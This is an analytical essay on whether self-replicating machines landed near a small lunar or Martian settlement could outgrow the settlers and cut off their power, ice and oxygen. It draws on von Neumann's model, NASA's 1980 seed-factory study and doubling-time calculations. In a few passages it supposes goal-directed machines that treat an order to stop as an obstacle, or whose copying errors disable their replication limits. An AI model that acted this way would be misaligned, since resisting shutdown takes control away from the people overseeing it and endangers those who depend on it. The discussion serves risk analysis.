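# Self-replicating machines in space and the risk to a small human settlement

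## The scenario and the machines it assumes

A self-replicating machine is a machine, or a factory of machines, that builds working copies of itself from material around it. Engineers have proposed such machines for the Moon and beyond for decades, mainly because freight from Earth is expensive and a machine that copies itself needs only one launch. Self-replication could also threaten a small settlement, which here means a permanent community off Earth of tens to a few thousand people. If such machines landed nearby, they could in principle multiply until the settlers no longer controlled the ground, power and materials they need to survive.

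No published study appears to model this exact case. Research on lunar factories, interstellar probes, settlement design, space law and the behaviour of AI systems covers parts of it, but those parts can only be connected by argument.

### From landing to loss of control

The scenario begins with a spacecraft landing a seed, the first load of machinery, from which all later copies descend. The seed would hold diggers, furnaces, machine tools, computers and a power source. To the settlers, the delivery might look like any other cargo mission, and they may well have asked for it.

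The machines then make their first copies by digging up soil, refining it, shaping the products into parts and assembling a second set of machinery beside the first. At this stage they are few and close together, so a handful of people with a vehicle could probably disconnect them. But the settlers have little reason to do so yet, because for the first few copies a factory that will never stop growing looks the same as one that is growing on schedule.

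The machines would compete with the settlement for land, because ground that suits a settlement tends to suit a factory too. Near the Moon's poles, both would benefit from the ridges that get the most sunlight and the ice in the dark craters nearby. The machines spread solar panels over the ridges, dig up the ice and block the routes between the ridges and the ice. They would do this without any hostility if they simply kept building where conditions are best.

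The last stage is loss of human control, meaning the settlers can no longer stop, redirect or remove the machines with what they have on site. Everyone may still be alive at that point, but if the settlers do not control the power to the plant that supplies their air, they are in a poor position to bargain, let alone fight.

Each stage depends on an assumption that could be wrong. The machines must multiply faster than the settlers or Earth can respond. They must do this without deliveries that someone could cancel. They must also keep going when people want them to stop, either because they have malfunctioned or because someone intended them to continue.

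### Who sends the machines, and what goes wrong

In the most ordinary version of the scenario, people send machines to help, but the machines' goals turn out to be wrong. If a factory's task is to produce as much metal as possible, nothing in that task keeps it off the settlers' best ground. The risk is higher with a goal-directed machine, one that plans towards an objective and can change its methods when something blocks it. Such a machine may treat a fence or an order to stop as another obstacle to plan around.

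A local factory may also start out as its designers intended and drift from the design later. Every copy receives its instructions from the machine that built it, so a copying error (an unintended change in those instructions) can pass to later copies. Such an error might even damage the instruction that limits further copying.

In another version, a hostile government, company or armed group sends the machines because it wants the site for itself. Better engineering would not help, since the machines do what their senders want and the senders control any means of stopping them.

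Lastly, the machines might come from another civilisation. Scientists have argued about self-replicating probes largely because nobody has ever found one, and in that debate Carl Sagan and William Newman warned that a prudent civilisation would not build them. Settlers could do little to prepare for alien machines, and there is no evidence that any are likely to arrive. The main concern here is human-made machines, whether badly instructed, drifting or hostile, because people can still decide whether to launch them and on what terms.

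### Von Neumann's kinematic machine

Many people once doubted that a machine could copy itself. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the proceedings of a NASA summer study, collects the usual objections. Some critics held that only living things reproduce, by definition. Others held that a machine can build only machines simpler than itself, just as an assembly line makes cars but no number of cars will ever make an assembly line. A more troublesome objection is that a machine needs a description of itself to build its duplicate. The description is part of the machine, so it must include a description of the description, and so on without end.

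The Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann found a way round this in the late 1940s. His first model, the kinematic machine, is a thought experiment about a physical robot. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) traces the model to lectures of 1948 and 1949. It reached print in 1951 and a wider public in 1955, when John Kemeny described it in *Scientific American*. Kemeny also set a standard for reproduction, which Freitas and Gilbreath repeat. A machine has to make another of its kind out of the inert matter around it, as living things do. He reasoned that it need not make a new object out of nothing, since human beings can't do that either.

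The kinematic machine sits in a "sea" of spare parts. It has an arm, some means of moving about, and a memory tape that holds its instructions. Following the tape, it picks up parts and tests them one at a time, throwing each back until it finds the one it needs. It finds the next part in the same way, joins the two, and continues until it has built a complete second body. The new body can't do anything yet because its tape is blank, so the parent copies its own tape onto it. The last instruction on the parent's tape is to activate the offspring's tape, and the offspring can then start building a copy of itself.

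This procedure avoids the regress because the machine uses the tape in two ways. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines, describes a design with three units: one that builds whatever machine a tape describes, one that copies tapes, and one that coordinates the other two. Let M be the three units together and d(M) the tape that describes them. The building unit reads d(M) as instructions and makes a new M. The copying unit duplicates d(M) mark by mark, without interpreting it, and the control unit puts the duplicate into the new body. M with d(M) has then produced a complete copy of itself, including the tape.

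The regress would arise only if the tape also had to describe itself, because it would then have to contain d(M + d(M + ...)) without end. The machine avoids this by copying the tape without interpreting it, much as a person can photocopy a page in a language she cannot read. Living cells also use their DNA in both ways, following it as instructions for making proteins and copying it when they divide.

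In this scenario, a unit that copies the tape without interpreting it will also copy any mistake on the tape, unless the designers add a check. According to Freitas and Gilbreath, von Neumann largely did not address whether a line of machines could become better, or merely different, over many copies.

The building unit answers the assembly-line objection because it is general. Given the right tape and enough parts, it can build any finite machine made from a fixed set of part types. The whole apparatus is made from those same parts, so a tape can describe it too, and the offspring need not be less complex than the parent. Von Neumann seems to have found the model of a robot in a sea of parts too loose to convince a determined sceptic. At the suggestion of the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, he moved to a grid of identical cells, each of which is in one of 29 states and changes according to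 its own state and those of its four neighbours. This model let him give the argument mathematical form in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, which Arthur Burks completed after von Neumann's death from his notes.

The proof settles a point of logic, but not whether anyone can build such a machine out of lunar soil. The kinematic model assumes that the sea supplies finished parts of just the right kinds. Von Neumann remarked that one could make the problem disappear by assuming parts that were complex enough. Freitas and Gilbreath give the example of a robot that "reproduces" just by inserting a fuse into another, otherwise complete robot, from which nobody would learn anything. A machine on the Moon would first have to make its parts, using rock, sunlight and perhaps some ice.

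The kinematic machine is not intelligent in any ordinary sense, since it follows its tape without understanding what it is doing. The scenario assumes machines that both copy themselves and plan. These abilities need not go together, and either could cause trouble without the other. A simple copier, for example, could overrun a site without any plan.

### Units, factories and what they must import

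The NASA study group distinguished two forms that self-replicating machinery could take, which Freitas and Merkle also discuss. In unit replication, an independent machine uses the material around it to make an identical copy of itself directly. Parent and offspring can both copy again, so their numbers grow exponentially, as those of bacteria do. In unit growth, the replicator is a factory made up of many specialist devices. None of them can copy itself, but together they can make every kind of device in the factory. Such a factory expands up to the limit of the resources it can reach. Von Neumann had already noted that one can break a self-reproducing system into parts that are all necessary for reproduction but do not themselves reproduce.

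To stop a population of self-copying units, settlers would have to find every one, since a single survivor could start again. A factory would stop growing if they disabled all its furnaces and the remaining devices could not make a new one without a furnace, even if hundreds of other machines still worked. But a factory would probably be larger and harder to approach, and one spread over several sites, each with a full set of devices, would be about as hard to stop as a population of units. This comparison is an inference from the two definitions, and no trial has tested it.

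Self-replicating systems also differ in how much they control themselves. Freitas and Merkle describe early systems that people in effect operate by remote control, using signals from outside. More mature systems take over more of their own control, possibly all of it. The threat scenario assumes a system that largely controls itself, because a factory that needs a human operator for every step would be a problem only through what the operator did.

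Any self-replicating machine worth the cost of a launch must also make something other than itself. In earlier work that the book quotes, Merkle argued that a device that could make only copies of itself would have little value, and that copying is a way to make other products cheaply. A replicator that someone pays to send will therefore probably be a general-purpose factory that can take new instructions. This flexibility is useful to its owners but less reassuring for nearby settlers, because a factory that can make solar panels and diggers on demand could also make things the settlers do not want.

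How far such a factory could get without help depends on its closure, the share of its own parts, materials and energy that it can supply. Engineers usually give closure as a share of mass. The NASA group assumed a seed of 100 tons for the Moon. If its closure were, for example, 95 per cent, each full copy would need 5 tons of imported parts. The engineering literature calls these parts "vitamins" because they are essential but needed only in small amounts. A high closure figure can therefore mislead. If the missing 5 per cent includes the computer chips, the machines that the factory builds will sit idle until chips arrive from elsewhere.

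Doubling time is the time it takes for the number of machines, or their total mass, to double. With a doubling time of one year, one seed becomes two factories after a year, four after two years and 1,024 after ten. With a doubling time of ten years, the same growth takes a century. This arithmetic assumes that every copy keeps copying and that nothing runs out. Under those assumptions, the doubling time determines whether the settlers who first encountered the seed or their great-grandchildren would have to deal with a thousand factories.

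### Where people have voiced the worry

The best-known expression of the fear that AI might follow people to another planet comes from a lunch in 2012, when Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, visited the rocket factory of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. *Ego, fear and money*, a *New York Times* article by Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), reports that Musk said he wanted to colonise Mars to escape overpopulation and other dangers on Earth. Hassabis answered that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow and destroy humanity there too. Musk had not thought of that and was speechless.

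Accounts of the conversation differ. In *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, an extract from his biography of Musk, Isaacson (2023) writes that Hassabis added AI to Musk's list of threats to civilisation, and that Musk fell silent for almost a minute and then invested 5 million dollars in DeepMind to keep watch on it. The extract does not mention machines that travel to Mars. The line "my AI will be able to follow you to Mars" comes from the investor Peter Thiel's version, which UnHerd (2025) reported thirteen years after the event. The gist is credible, but the exact words deserve little weight.

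Hassabis does not mention machines that copy themselves in any of these versions. As the *New York Times* tells it, his point is that distance gives no protection against an intelligence that can cross it. With self-replicating machines, that intelligence would not need to bring an army, since one cargo load might be enough to make one. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence Could Mean Success* (2026) reports that Musk now thinks humanity's success could involve spreading superintelligence beyond Earth, though he still has concerns about its safety. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system, and Musk had long used the image as a warning.

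Novelists wrote about the subject well before technology companies did. Fred Saberhagen's Berserker stories, which began in 1963, concern self-replicating war machines that wiped out their makers' enemies, then their makers, and went on to hunt all other life. In Stanisław Lem's *The Invincible* (1964), a crew lands on a planet where swarms of tiny machines, apparently descended from an alien ship's robots, have displaced larger and cleverer ones, although no one designed them to. James P. Hogan's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979) opens on the Moon, where a computer system finds a quick way to clear a ridge that nearly kills the surveyors there. Scientists then put a more advanced system on a space station to test whether people could still switch it off.

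Outside fiction, there are four views of the danger to a settlement. The most alarming is that the machines would overwhelm a small community before it could respond. Those who stress imported parts expect the machines to stay dependent on Earth, which could stop the deliveries. Others would build limits into the machines, such as a generation limit, which caps the number of times a line may copy itself, or a kill switch, meaning any way for people to stop the machines from working or copying. The most cautious would keep the machines away from settlements altogether. Much of the disagreement is about whether copying errors would make the machines dangerous and whether intelligent machines would keep to the limits people set for them.

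## How fast a shipload of machines could outnumber the settlers

The fear that machines would overwhelm a small settlement depends on exponential growth. Each new machine helps build more, so the total multiplies by the same factor in each period. The human population can grow exponentially too, but far more slowly, and settlers can't raise their birth rate enough to keep up.

### The growth formula and a worked case

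If nothing holds the machines back, their number follows a simple formula:

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

N₀ is the number of machines that landed, t is the time since they began copying themselves, N(t) is the number of machines at time t, and T is the doubling time, in the same units as t.

Suppose 50 machines land beside a settlement of 1,000 people whose number grows by 2 per cent a year. After t years there are 1,000 × 1.02^t people, so the machines draw level when

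50 × 2^(t/T) = 1,000 × 1.02^t

Taking logarithms and solving for t gives

t = ln 20 / (ln 2/T − ln 1.02)

where T is in years and the 20 appears because there are twenty people to each machine at the start. With a doubling time of 90 days, the machines outnumber the settlers after about 13 months. With a doubling time of one year it takes about 4.4 years, and with five years it takes about 25. These results are arithmetic on chosen numbers, and no published study reports them.

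How long the settlers outnumber the machines depends almost entirely on T, the machines' doubling time. If T is one year, 10,000 people would stay ahead for about 7.9 years, only three and a half years longer than 1,000 people would. The settlers' growth matters even less, unless the machines are very slow. At 2 per cent a year the settlement doubles every 35 years, so machines that took longer than that to double would never catch up.

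### NASA's 100-ton seed

The one-year figure comes from NASA's 1980 summer study, whose proceedings Freitas and Gilbreath edited. The study's seed unfolds into a disc 120 metres across. Five paving robots melt the soil with focused sunlight to make a floor of basalt slabs. Mining robots, which are modified front loaders, dig a ring-shaped pit around the floor. A chemical plant extracts the useful elements from the soil. One set of machines casts and cuts parts from them, and another assembles the parts. A central computer directs the work, radio beacons guide the robots, and a canopy of solar cells three or four metres above the ground supplies power.

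The group estimates that these parts would weigh 63 to 146 tons in total and need 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts of power. Most of the range in weight comes from the chemical plant, which could weigh 15 to 76 tons. The nominal seed weighs 100 tons, uses 1.7 megawatts and makes 100 tons of its own components in a year.

That year is an assumption. The group called it a "strawman" value, a provisional figure for others to criticise, and then estimated the machinery needed to meet it. Freitas and Zachary (1981), who presented the same design the following year, describe the numbers as "only crude estimates". They also explain the choice of 100 tons. Four Apollo missions could have landed roughly that much, and some of the equipment would not work well at a much smaller size. The figure also lay between an earlier 433-ton design for an interstellar probe and some lighter estimates for lunar factories.

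Each working year in the study's growth table also takes two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory is idle during the two-week lunar night. The first working year is spent unpacking and paving, with no copying. The table reaches 1,024 seeds after 11 working years, or 22 calendar years. If the 50 machines in the worked case kept to this timetable, they would outnumber the settlers a little over 11 years after landing, instead of 4.4 years.

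The study's text wrongly gives the yearly output of N seeds as 100 × log₂ N tons, which is only 1,000 tons for 1,024 seeds. The table gives 102,400 tons, which is correct if each seed makes 100 tons a year. Freitas and Zachary repeat the faulty formula.

The same table also shows faster growth for machines that all work together on the next seed instead of each building its own copy. New equipment then starts work sooner, and the number of seeds grows about 2.7-fold each working year instead of doubling. Output passes a million tons a year after ten working years. This assumes that thousands of machines can work on one building site without getting in each other's way, which seems doubtful.

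If a working year means a full year of running time, the seed's 1.7 megawatts comes to about 150 kilowatt-hours for each kilogram of new factory. To copy itself in 90 days of running time, the seed would need about four times the power and would have to handle soil and parts four times as fast, without getting heavier.

### Shorter and longer estimates

The 90-day figure comes from workshops held by Gerard O'Neill's Space Studies Institute between 1978 and 1980. According to Freitas and Merkle, the workshops considered lunar factories of 15 to 107 tons that would double every 90 days. These factories would copy only part of themselves. People on Earth would control many of the jobs by radio and video, and the participants thought the technology of the time could not replace the human repairman in space. NASA's group had seen these estimates when it settled on 100 tons, so the two sets of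 figures are not independent.

In 1990 O'Neill made an even more hopeful proposal. He would start with less than 50 tons of equipment and double it seven times, with doubling times as short as two months, to reach a system that could process 100,000 tons of lunar material a year. He thought the system could be running at full scale between 2002 and 2005. As of 2003 the institute had found no research proposals on self-replication that met its criteria for funding.

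In 1995, Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt designed a system of self-replicating robots for deserts on Earth. The robots, called "auxons", are 10 to 30 centimetres long and run on electrified ceramic tracks. Some scrape up soil and carry it to ovens, while others shape what the ovens produce into parts and solar panels. In *Robot, Build Thyself*, Bass pictures them covering the New Mexico desert for hundreds of miles in every direction. In theory, the auxon population doubles every three to six months, but Freitas and Merkle point out that the designers did not try to show that the colony could obtain every material it needs. The system also uses air, which the Moon lacks.

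In the lecture *Self-Replicating Machines are the only means through which to spread*, the engineer Alex Ellery (2021) starts with one 10-tonne factory on the Moon, allows six months for each generation, and calculates that there would be more than 1.5 million factories after 13 generations, or six and a half years. His formula is P = (1 + r)^n, where P is the number of factories, r is the number of copies each factory makes per generation, and n is the number of generations. His result requires r = 2, which gives 3^13, or 1,594,323 factories. If each factory makes only one copy per generation, there are 8,192 factories after 13 generations, and reaching 1.5 million takes more than ten years. With r = 2, each factory must build 20 tonnes of machinery in six months, which is its own mass every three months. Ellery assumes this rate and does not derive it from a working factory.

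A calculation from industrial data gives a slower pace. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), an online essay, estimates how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work and all output went into more machinery. It uses US government tables of what 398 industries buy from one another, and data on how much equipment each industry needs and how fast that equipment wears out. With free labour and plants staffed around the clock, the economy could grow at a rate of 0.85 a year, doubling in about ten months. The cost of robots and computers lowers the rate to 0.79, more expensive mining and energy lower it to 0.70, and construction delays lower it to 0.59, a doubling time of 1.2 years. If every plant ran every hour of the week, the doubling time would be nine months.

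Forethought, a research organisation that interviewed the essay's author, sums up the result as roughly annual doubling. According to the essay, this agrees with earlier estimates that assume full automation, including one by Davidson and Hadshar from 2025. But the calculation is for a whole industrial economy on Earth, with oil, air and a supplier for every part, and a seed on the Moon would have none of these. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels and batteries in the model lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.45 per year, even before counting construction delays, so doubling takes about a year and a half.

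Robot production on Earth provides a real-world comparison. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that this output was doubling every six months. They warn against relying on the trend, because it starts from a tiny base and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Output of industrial robot arms, a mature product, doubles about every eight years, and the average doubling time across all the robot types they studied is about three years. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more elsewhere. These figures describe human workers making robots from purchased parts, so they don't measure self-replication.

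Living things provide the only large set of measured copying times. Freitas and Merkle plotted copying time against mass for 126 species and nine artificial systems, most of which nobody has built, and found that the time grows roughly as the fourth root of the mass. Their trend line is t = 1.78 × 10⁷ × M^(1/4), with t in seconds and M in kilograms. They describe NASA's factory as lying close to the line, but the chart covers so many orders of magnitude that even a tenfold difference looks small. For the factory's 100 tons the formula gives about ten years, ten times the study's assumption, and for Ellery's 10 tonnes it gives more than five years instead of six months. Freitas and Merkle caution that nobody has established whether the biological rule applies to machines. One artificial replicator on the chart that does exist, a LEGO robot, copies itself in much less time than the formula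 gives, but it is a simple device and does not have to make its parts from rock.

The table applies each doubling time to the same 50 machines and 1,000 settlers. The figures in the last column were calculated for this report and don't appear in any of the sources. The "Hive" is a proposed colony of intelligent mining machines in the asteroid belt, which came from another 1980 workshop and is described in the NASA proceedings.

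| Estimate | Doubling time | Basis | Machines outnumber settlers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neill, in Freitas and Merkle | 2 months at best | Proposal, partial copying | 9 months |
| Space Studies Institute, in Freitas and Merkle | 90 days | Workshop estimate, partial copying | 13 months |
| Lackner and Wendt, in Freitas and Merkle | 3 to 6 months | Design assumption | 13 months to 2.2 years |
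| Ellery | 3.8 months (tripling every 6) | Design assumption | 1.4 years |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion* | 9 months to 1.2 years | Model using data on US industry | 3 to 5 years |
| NASA seed, in Freitas and Gilbreath | 2 calendar years, after 2 years of set-up | Design assumption | 11 years |
| "Hive", in Freitas and Gilbreath | 5 years | Workshop suggestion | 25 years |
| Trend line for 100 tons, in Freitas and Merkle | 10 years | Extrapolation, mainly from living species | 60 years |

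Nobody has measured the doubling time of a machine that makes itself from raw rock, because no such machine exists. Estimates range from nine months to sixty years, and the shortest come from people who were arguing for building the machines.

### Why the warning comes late

Exponential growth is easy to overlook until it is nearly complete. If the machines used 1/1,024 of the power a site can supply, or about a tenth of one per cent, nobody in the settlement would notice a shortage. But 1,024 is 2^10, so the machines would be only ten doublings from using all of it. With a doubling time of 90 days, that would take about two and a half years. Halfway through that period, they would still use only about 3 per cent of the power, and they would go from using half to using all of it in the last 90 days.

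Help from Earth might not reach Mars in time. Favourable launch dates for Mars come about every 26 months, long enough for almost nine doublings at 90 days each. A population that looked harmless at one launch date could be more than 400 times larger by the next. The Moon is only days away, so settlers there would have a much better chance of getting help.

If the settlers destroyed 90 per cent of the machines, the rest would return to the original number in only 3.3 doublings, or about ten months at 90 days each. To keep the number steady, the settlers would have to destroy half of the machines after every doubling. They might manage this with a hundred machines, but probably not with a hundred thousand.

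Settlers who counted the machines each month, instead of waiting for a shortage, would see the doubling within the first half-year. But if they had ordered a growing factory, they would also need to know in advance how large it was meant to become, so they could tell whether it had grown too much.

### What slows the growth

Real populations don't follow the formula for long. Freitas and Merkle list four conditions for continuous exponential growth: the machines must have plenty of material, energy and information; they must be able to get rid of waste and heat; they must have room to spread; and they must not wear out or be destroyed too quickly. If any condition fails, growth slows and may stop.

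Lack of space can slow growth early. If identical square factories stand side by side on flat ground, each can place copies only on its four sides. Those in the middle are soon surrounded and can no longer copy themselves, so only the factories at the edge add to the total. Freitas and Merkle quote a formula for one such layout, P = 2n² − 6n + 8, where P is the number of factories after n rounds of copying. It matches ordinary doubling from the second round to the fourth, giving 4, 8 and 16 factories. After ten rounds it gives 148, compared with 1,024 from doubling, and after twenty it gives 688, compared with more than a million.

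This limit would come too late to stop the machines from outnumbering a small settlement. In the example with a one-year doubling time, they pass the settlers after about four and a half doublings, roughly when crowding begins. They could also avoid some crowding. Freitas and Gilbreath note that a factory could keep supply routes open to its interior, or build new seeds and send them to distant sites.

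Distance then also slows growth, because no population can spread faster than its members can travel. Packed together, 1,024 of NASA's seeds would cover about 11.6 square kilometres, a disc almost 4 kilometres across. Vehicles would spend more of their time hauling soil and parts and less of it building. Machines that moved to new ground would avoid the long hauls, but they would have to carry a complete set of equipment.

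Ice and well-lit ground are scarcer than ordinary soil and would probably run out first. NASA's group estimated that its factory would process about 45 tons of soil for each ton of machinery it built. At a typical soil density, one copy would need a layer only about 24 centimetres deep over the factory's own footprint. But a square kilometre of good ground would hold about 88 seeds, so one seed would fill it in fewer than seven doublings, and that limit would not protect settlers who relied on the same ground.

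Nearly all the power that machines use ends up as heat, and the Moon has no air to carry it away. NASA's seed would release about 150 watts per square metre of its footprint. A black surface at 27 °C radiates about 460 watts per square metre. If the factory copied itself four times as fast on the same ground, it would release about 600 watts per square metre, so it would have to run hotter, spread out or build radiators. Radiators would add to the mass each copy must reproduce.

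Wear slows growth. If b is the rate at which machines produce copies and m is the rate at which they fail, the population grows at b − m. Machines that would double every year if none failed have b = 0.69 per year. If a tenth of them fail each year, the doubling time rises to about 14 months. If they last less than a year and a half on average, the population shrinks. Lackner and Wendt assumed that auxons would survive for several growth cycles, but nobody knows how long a digger would last in abrasive lunar dust with only other machines to repair it.

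The owners' demand for other products may be the most effective limit on replication, because machines that make those products are not making copies. NASA's group expected its factory to grow until it could meet demand and then switch to production. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that diverting some output to consumption lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 years to about 2.2 years. Freitas and Merkle write that an investor has little reason to pay for up to twenty years of growth before the factory makes anything to sell. Commercial pressure would not restrain a hostile sender, or a badly instructed machine that postponed its useful work to build more capacity first.

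Switching factories from copying themselves to other work does little to slow growth unless it happens early. Freitas and Gilbreath describe a plan in which each factory makes three copies, one after another, and then stops copying. After nine rounds there are 326 factories, compared with 512 if none stops. Most factories in a growing population are young, so growth slows only slightly when the older ones stop copying.

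Ecologists often combine such limits in the logistic equation, in which growth per machine is proportional to 1 − N/K, where N is the number of machines and K is the largest number the site can support. When the site is a tenth full, the machines still multiply at 90 per cent of their full speed. Physical limits therefore do little to slow growth in the early years, and they protect the settlers only if K is low. In a settlement of 1,000 people, a limit of 800 machines would prevent the machines from ever outnumbering the settlers, but a limit of 100,000 would offer almost no protection.

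### Why numbers alone do not give dominance

Machines can outnumber people without controlling them. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world's factories made about 33 million wheeled robots in 2025, most of them vacuum cleaners. That is more than the population of many countries, and those countries have not lost control to robots.

Counting machines is especially misleading for the factories of specialised machines that Freitas and Merkle describe, since a thousand diggers can't make more machines without a furnace. The settlers would also have their own machines, and they might control a cable, a road or a supply of imported parts that the replicating machines needed. To dominate the settlement, the replicating machines would have to control something that the settlers could neither replace nor take back.

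Power use is a better measure than headcount, and it can make the threat look more urgent. Suppose, for illustration, that each settler needs 10 kilowatts for air, water, heat and food, or 10 megawatts for 1,000 people. Six of NASA's seeds would use about as much. If each seed contained 50 machines, the machines descended from a single seed would match the settlement's power demand before their third doubling, when there were only about 300 of them.

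## Why a small settlement would have little power to resist

A power shortage would hurt the settlers more than the machines. A machine that loses power can stop and restart when the supply returns, but people need air, pressure, water, food and warmth without a break. Off Earth, all of these depend on equipment that has to keep running.

### What people need and machines don't

According to NASA's *Environmental Control & Life Support System (ECLSS)* (2023), a brief for spacecraft designers, people can live indefinitely at pressures between about a third of an atmosphere and one atmosphere. The temperature has to stay between 18 and 27 °C, and carbon dioxide below 3 millimetres of mercury, about 0.4 per cent of sea-level pressure. Each person eats about 3,035 kilocalories a day. For stays on the surface of another world, NASA (2023) allows each person 0.84 kilograms of oxygen and a total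 of 3.2 kilograms of water a day, with the water used for drinking, preparing food, washing and flushing.

That allowance suits a short expedition better than a town. The National Space Society's *Regenerative Life Support* reproduces 1990 design values for a space station with showers and a laundry, which total 31 kilograms of supplies per person per day, more than four-fifths of it washing water. Recycling greatly reduces the need for new water (the International Space Station recovers up to 90 per cent of the fluid it collects), but the settlement then depends on another machine that must keep running.

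Power per person depends mostly on how the settlement grows its food. Splitting water to make one person's daily 0.84 kilograms of oxygen takes at least 170 watts, whatever the equipment. A person's food supplies energy at a rate of about 150 watts. If lamps and crops together turned 2 per cent of the electricity into food energy, the lighting alone would take more than 7 kilowatts per person. That efficiency is assumed, but 10 kilowatts per person seems a reasonable figure for a settlement that farms under lamps. One small fission reactor of the kind NASA has planned for the Moon would supply about that much, so 1,000 settlers would need about 1,000 reactors.

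Settlers would also need shielding from radiation. In *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet*, Salotti (2020) says engineers generally recommend covering a habitat with a few metres of soil. He thinks, though, that settlers might accept less shielding, and a life a few years shorter, in return for sunlight and windows.

The settlers would run out of breathable air before any other supply. A person breathes out about a kilogram of carbon dioxide a day. If each person had 100 cubic metres of air and the plant that cleans it stopped, the carbon dioxide would pass NASA's limit in less than a day. After about a week it would reach ten times the limit, which endangers life. Stored oxygen and chemical filters would give the settlers more time, but they would still have only days or weeks to get the plant back, whereas a digger or a furnace has no such deadline.

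### The few places worth having

Machines could threaten these supplies by occupying the ground that provides them, without touching the settlement. *Concentrated Lunar Resources* (Elvis, Krolikowski and Milligan, 2021) surveyed the parts of the Moon that future missions are likely to want and found that there are typically fewer than ten key sites of each type, each a few kilometres across, on a surface of 38 million square kilometres.

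Sunlight is the clearest case. The brightest polar ridges, the "Peaks of Eternal Light", cover only a few square kilometres in all. Some are close to dark craters, or cold traps, that may hold ice. *The Peaks of Eternal Light* (2016), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, calls this pairing of power and resources the "jackpot".

If machines took the one ice deposit within reach of the settlers' vehicles, the settlers would run short of water long before the Moon ran out of ice. Elvis and colleagues cite estimates of up to a billion tons of ice on the whole Moon, enough for a city of a million people for a thousand years if it recycled water as well as the space station does. That total is very uncertain, and only 3.5 per cent of cold traps show signs of ice at the surface.

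Elvis and colleagues also describe how someone could close off a site without claiming it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids nations to appropriate any part of the Moon, so nobody may put up a fence, but an operator could place solar panels in a ring and join them with cables strung on poles. A wheeled rover could then enter only by damaging equipment, and the operator would control whatever lay inside. A factory that spread its panels around an ice deposit could do the same without anyone intending it. Tall panels would also cast very long shadows, because the polar Sun stays near the horizon. The Sun circles the horizon once a month, so one tower would shade its neighbours only briefly, but a long row could shade a settlement's panels for much of the month.

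The settlers would have no obvious place to take a complaint. The Outer Space Treaty expects parties to consult when one interferes with another, but Elvis and colleagues point out that no forum exists for these consultations. *Space Diplomacy Toward a Legal Regime for Space Resource Activities* (2026) still describes the governance of lunar resources as undeveloped.

On Mars, competition for sites would probably be milder because the atmosphere is mostly carbon dioxide, and a suitable machine can make oxygen from it anywhere on the planet. Good ice would still be worth competing for.

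### How reliance becomes permanent

A settlement might also choose to depend on the machines for its air. Lunar soil is more than 40 per cent oxygen by mass, and a factory that refines metals from it could release oxygen as a by-product. NASA's 100-ton seed factory would process about 4,500 tons of soil a year. Capturing about a sixth of the oxygen in that soil would supply 1,000 people, who breathe about 307 tonnes a year.

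At first the settlers would keep their own oxygen plant as a backup. But it would take up working hours and spare parts, and each year without a failure would make it look more wasteful. Salotti puts the life of modern tools at about ten years, so an idle plant that nobody maintained would soon be unusable. He also lists the loss of know-how among the ways a small society can collapse, and the people who ran the plant would retire or leave. Plentiful oxygen would also let the settlement grow. If the old plant could support 1,000 people and the population had reached 2,000, going back to it would leave half of them without oxygen.

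By then the settlers could no longer safely refuse the machines, even though nobody had attacked the settlement and the settlers had never voted to give up control. This sequence can't be tested because no such settlement exists, but each step would seem sensible at the time. *Technologized Reproduction in Space* already mentions AI, alongside immigration, as a way for a small community in space to become self-sufficient.

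The astrobiologist Charles Cockell has studied the same dependence as a political problem, out of concern about human tyrants. His article *An essay on extraterrestrial liberty* argues that lethal surroundings will force settlers to accept more regulation than people have ever known on Earth, and that their reliance on one another will give whoever is in charge the means to control them. A related article, *Liberty and the Limits to the Extraterrestrial State*, identifies oxygen production as the clearest case of dangerous monopoly. Settlers can survive without many things a government might withhold, but not without air, and they can't leave for a place where it is freely available.

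Settlers couldn't solve this by doing without central control. Writing about his book *Interplanetary Liberty*, Cockell (2022) calls centralised power inevitable off Earth, because anarchy would be disastrous where the surroundings can kill at once. He also thinks good organisation makes everyone safer. In *Freedom Engineering in Space*, an interview with Space Settlement Progress, he recommends spreading oxygen production over many sites and methods. The interviewer objected that some systems can never be duplicated, and that a would-be tyrant would target those first. Cockell agreed, and said the aim is to reduce the number of single points of control, since nobody can remove them all.

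Someone can control a settlement's oxygen without controlling its air plant. Ground Based Space Matters' *Freedom Engineering* (2021) considers giving each habitat its own MOXIE, a NASA device that makes oxygen from carbon dioxide in the Martian atmosphere. The device needs a zirconium catalyst, so anyone who controlled the catalyst could still control the oxygen. Settlers who owned their air machines but got the parts from a self-replicating factory would depend on that factory in the same way.

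If a goal-directed machine ran the settlement's air plant as part of a larger job, the settlers couldn't switch it off without cutting off their own air. Cockell's argument would therefore apply even if the machine had no goal of gaining power over people.

### How many people the settlement can spare

Guarding or inspecting machines takes labour, and a small settlement may have none to spare. Salotti modelled how many people could survive on Mars if help from Earth stopped, by comparing the working hours that survival requires with the hours the settlers can provide. In his model, people in larger groups share equipment and specialise, so each person needs fewer hours for survival tasks and has more time left over than in a small group. The model divides the time for each task by a sharing factor, n^α, where n is the number of settlers and α depends on the task. For managing the air, α is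 0.7, so each of 110 settlers spends about 1/27 of the time that a person living alone would need. For farming, α is 0.3, and the time falls only to about a quarter.

Salotti calculates that a settlement of 110 people would have just enough hours for the work it requires. He assumes they share one dome, grow food in glass greenhouses, and make their own iron, glass, clothes and solar cells without computers or robots. About half their working time goes to social tasks such as raising children, health care and cultural events.

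Salotti calls 110 a rough estimate, and his paper also seems to contain an error. He sets the time available for work at 31.25 per cent of the total, which is three-quarters of 41.7 per cent. But 41.7 per cent is the share of the day people spend sleeping, eating and washing. Three-quarters of the remaining 58.3 per cent is about 44 per cent.

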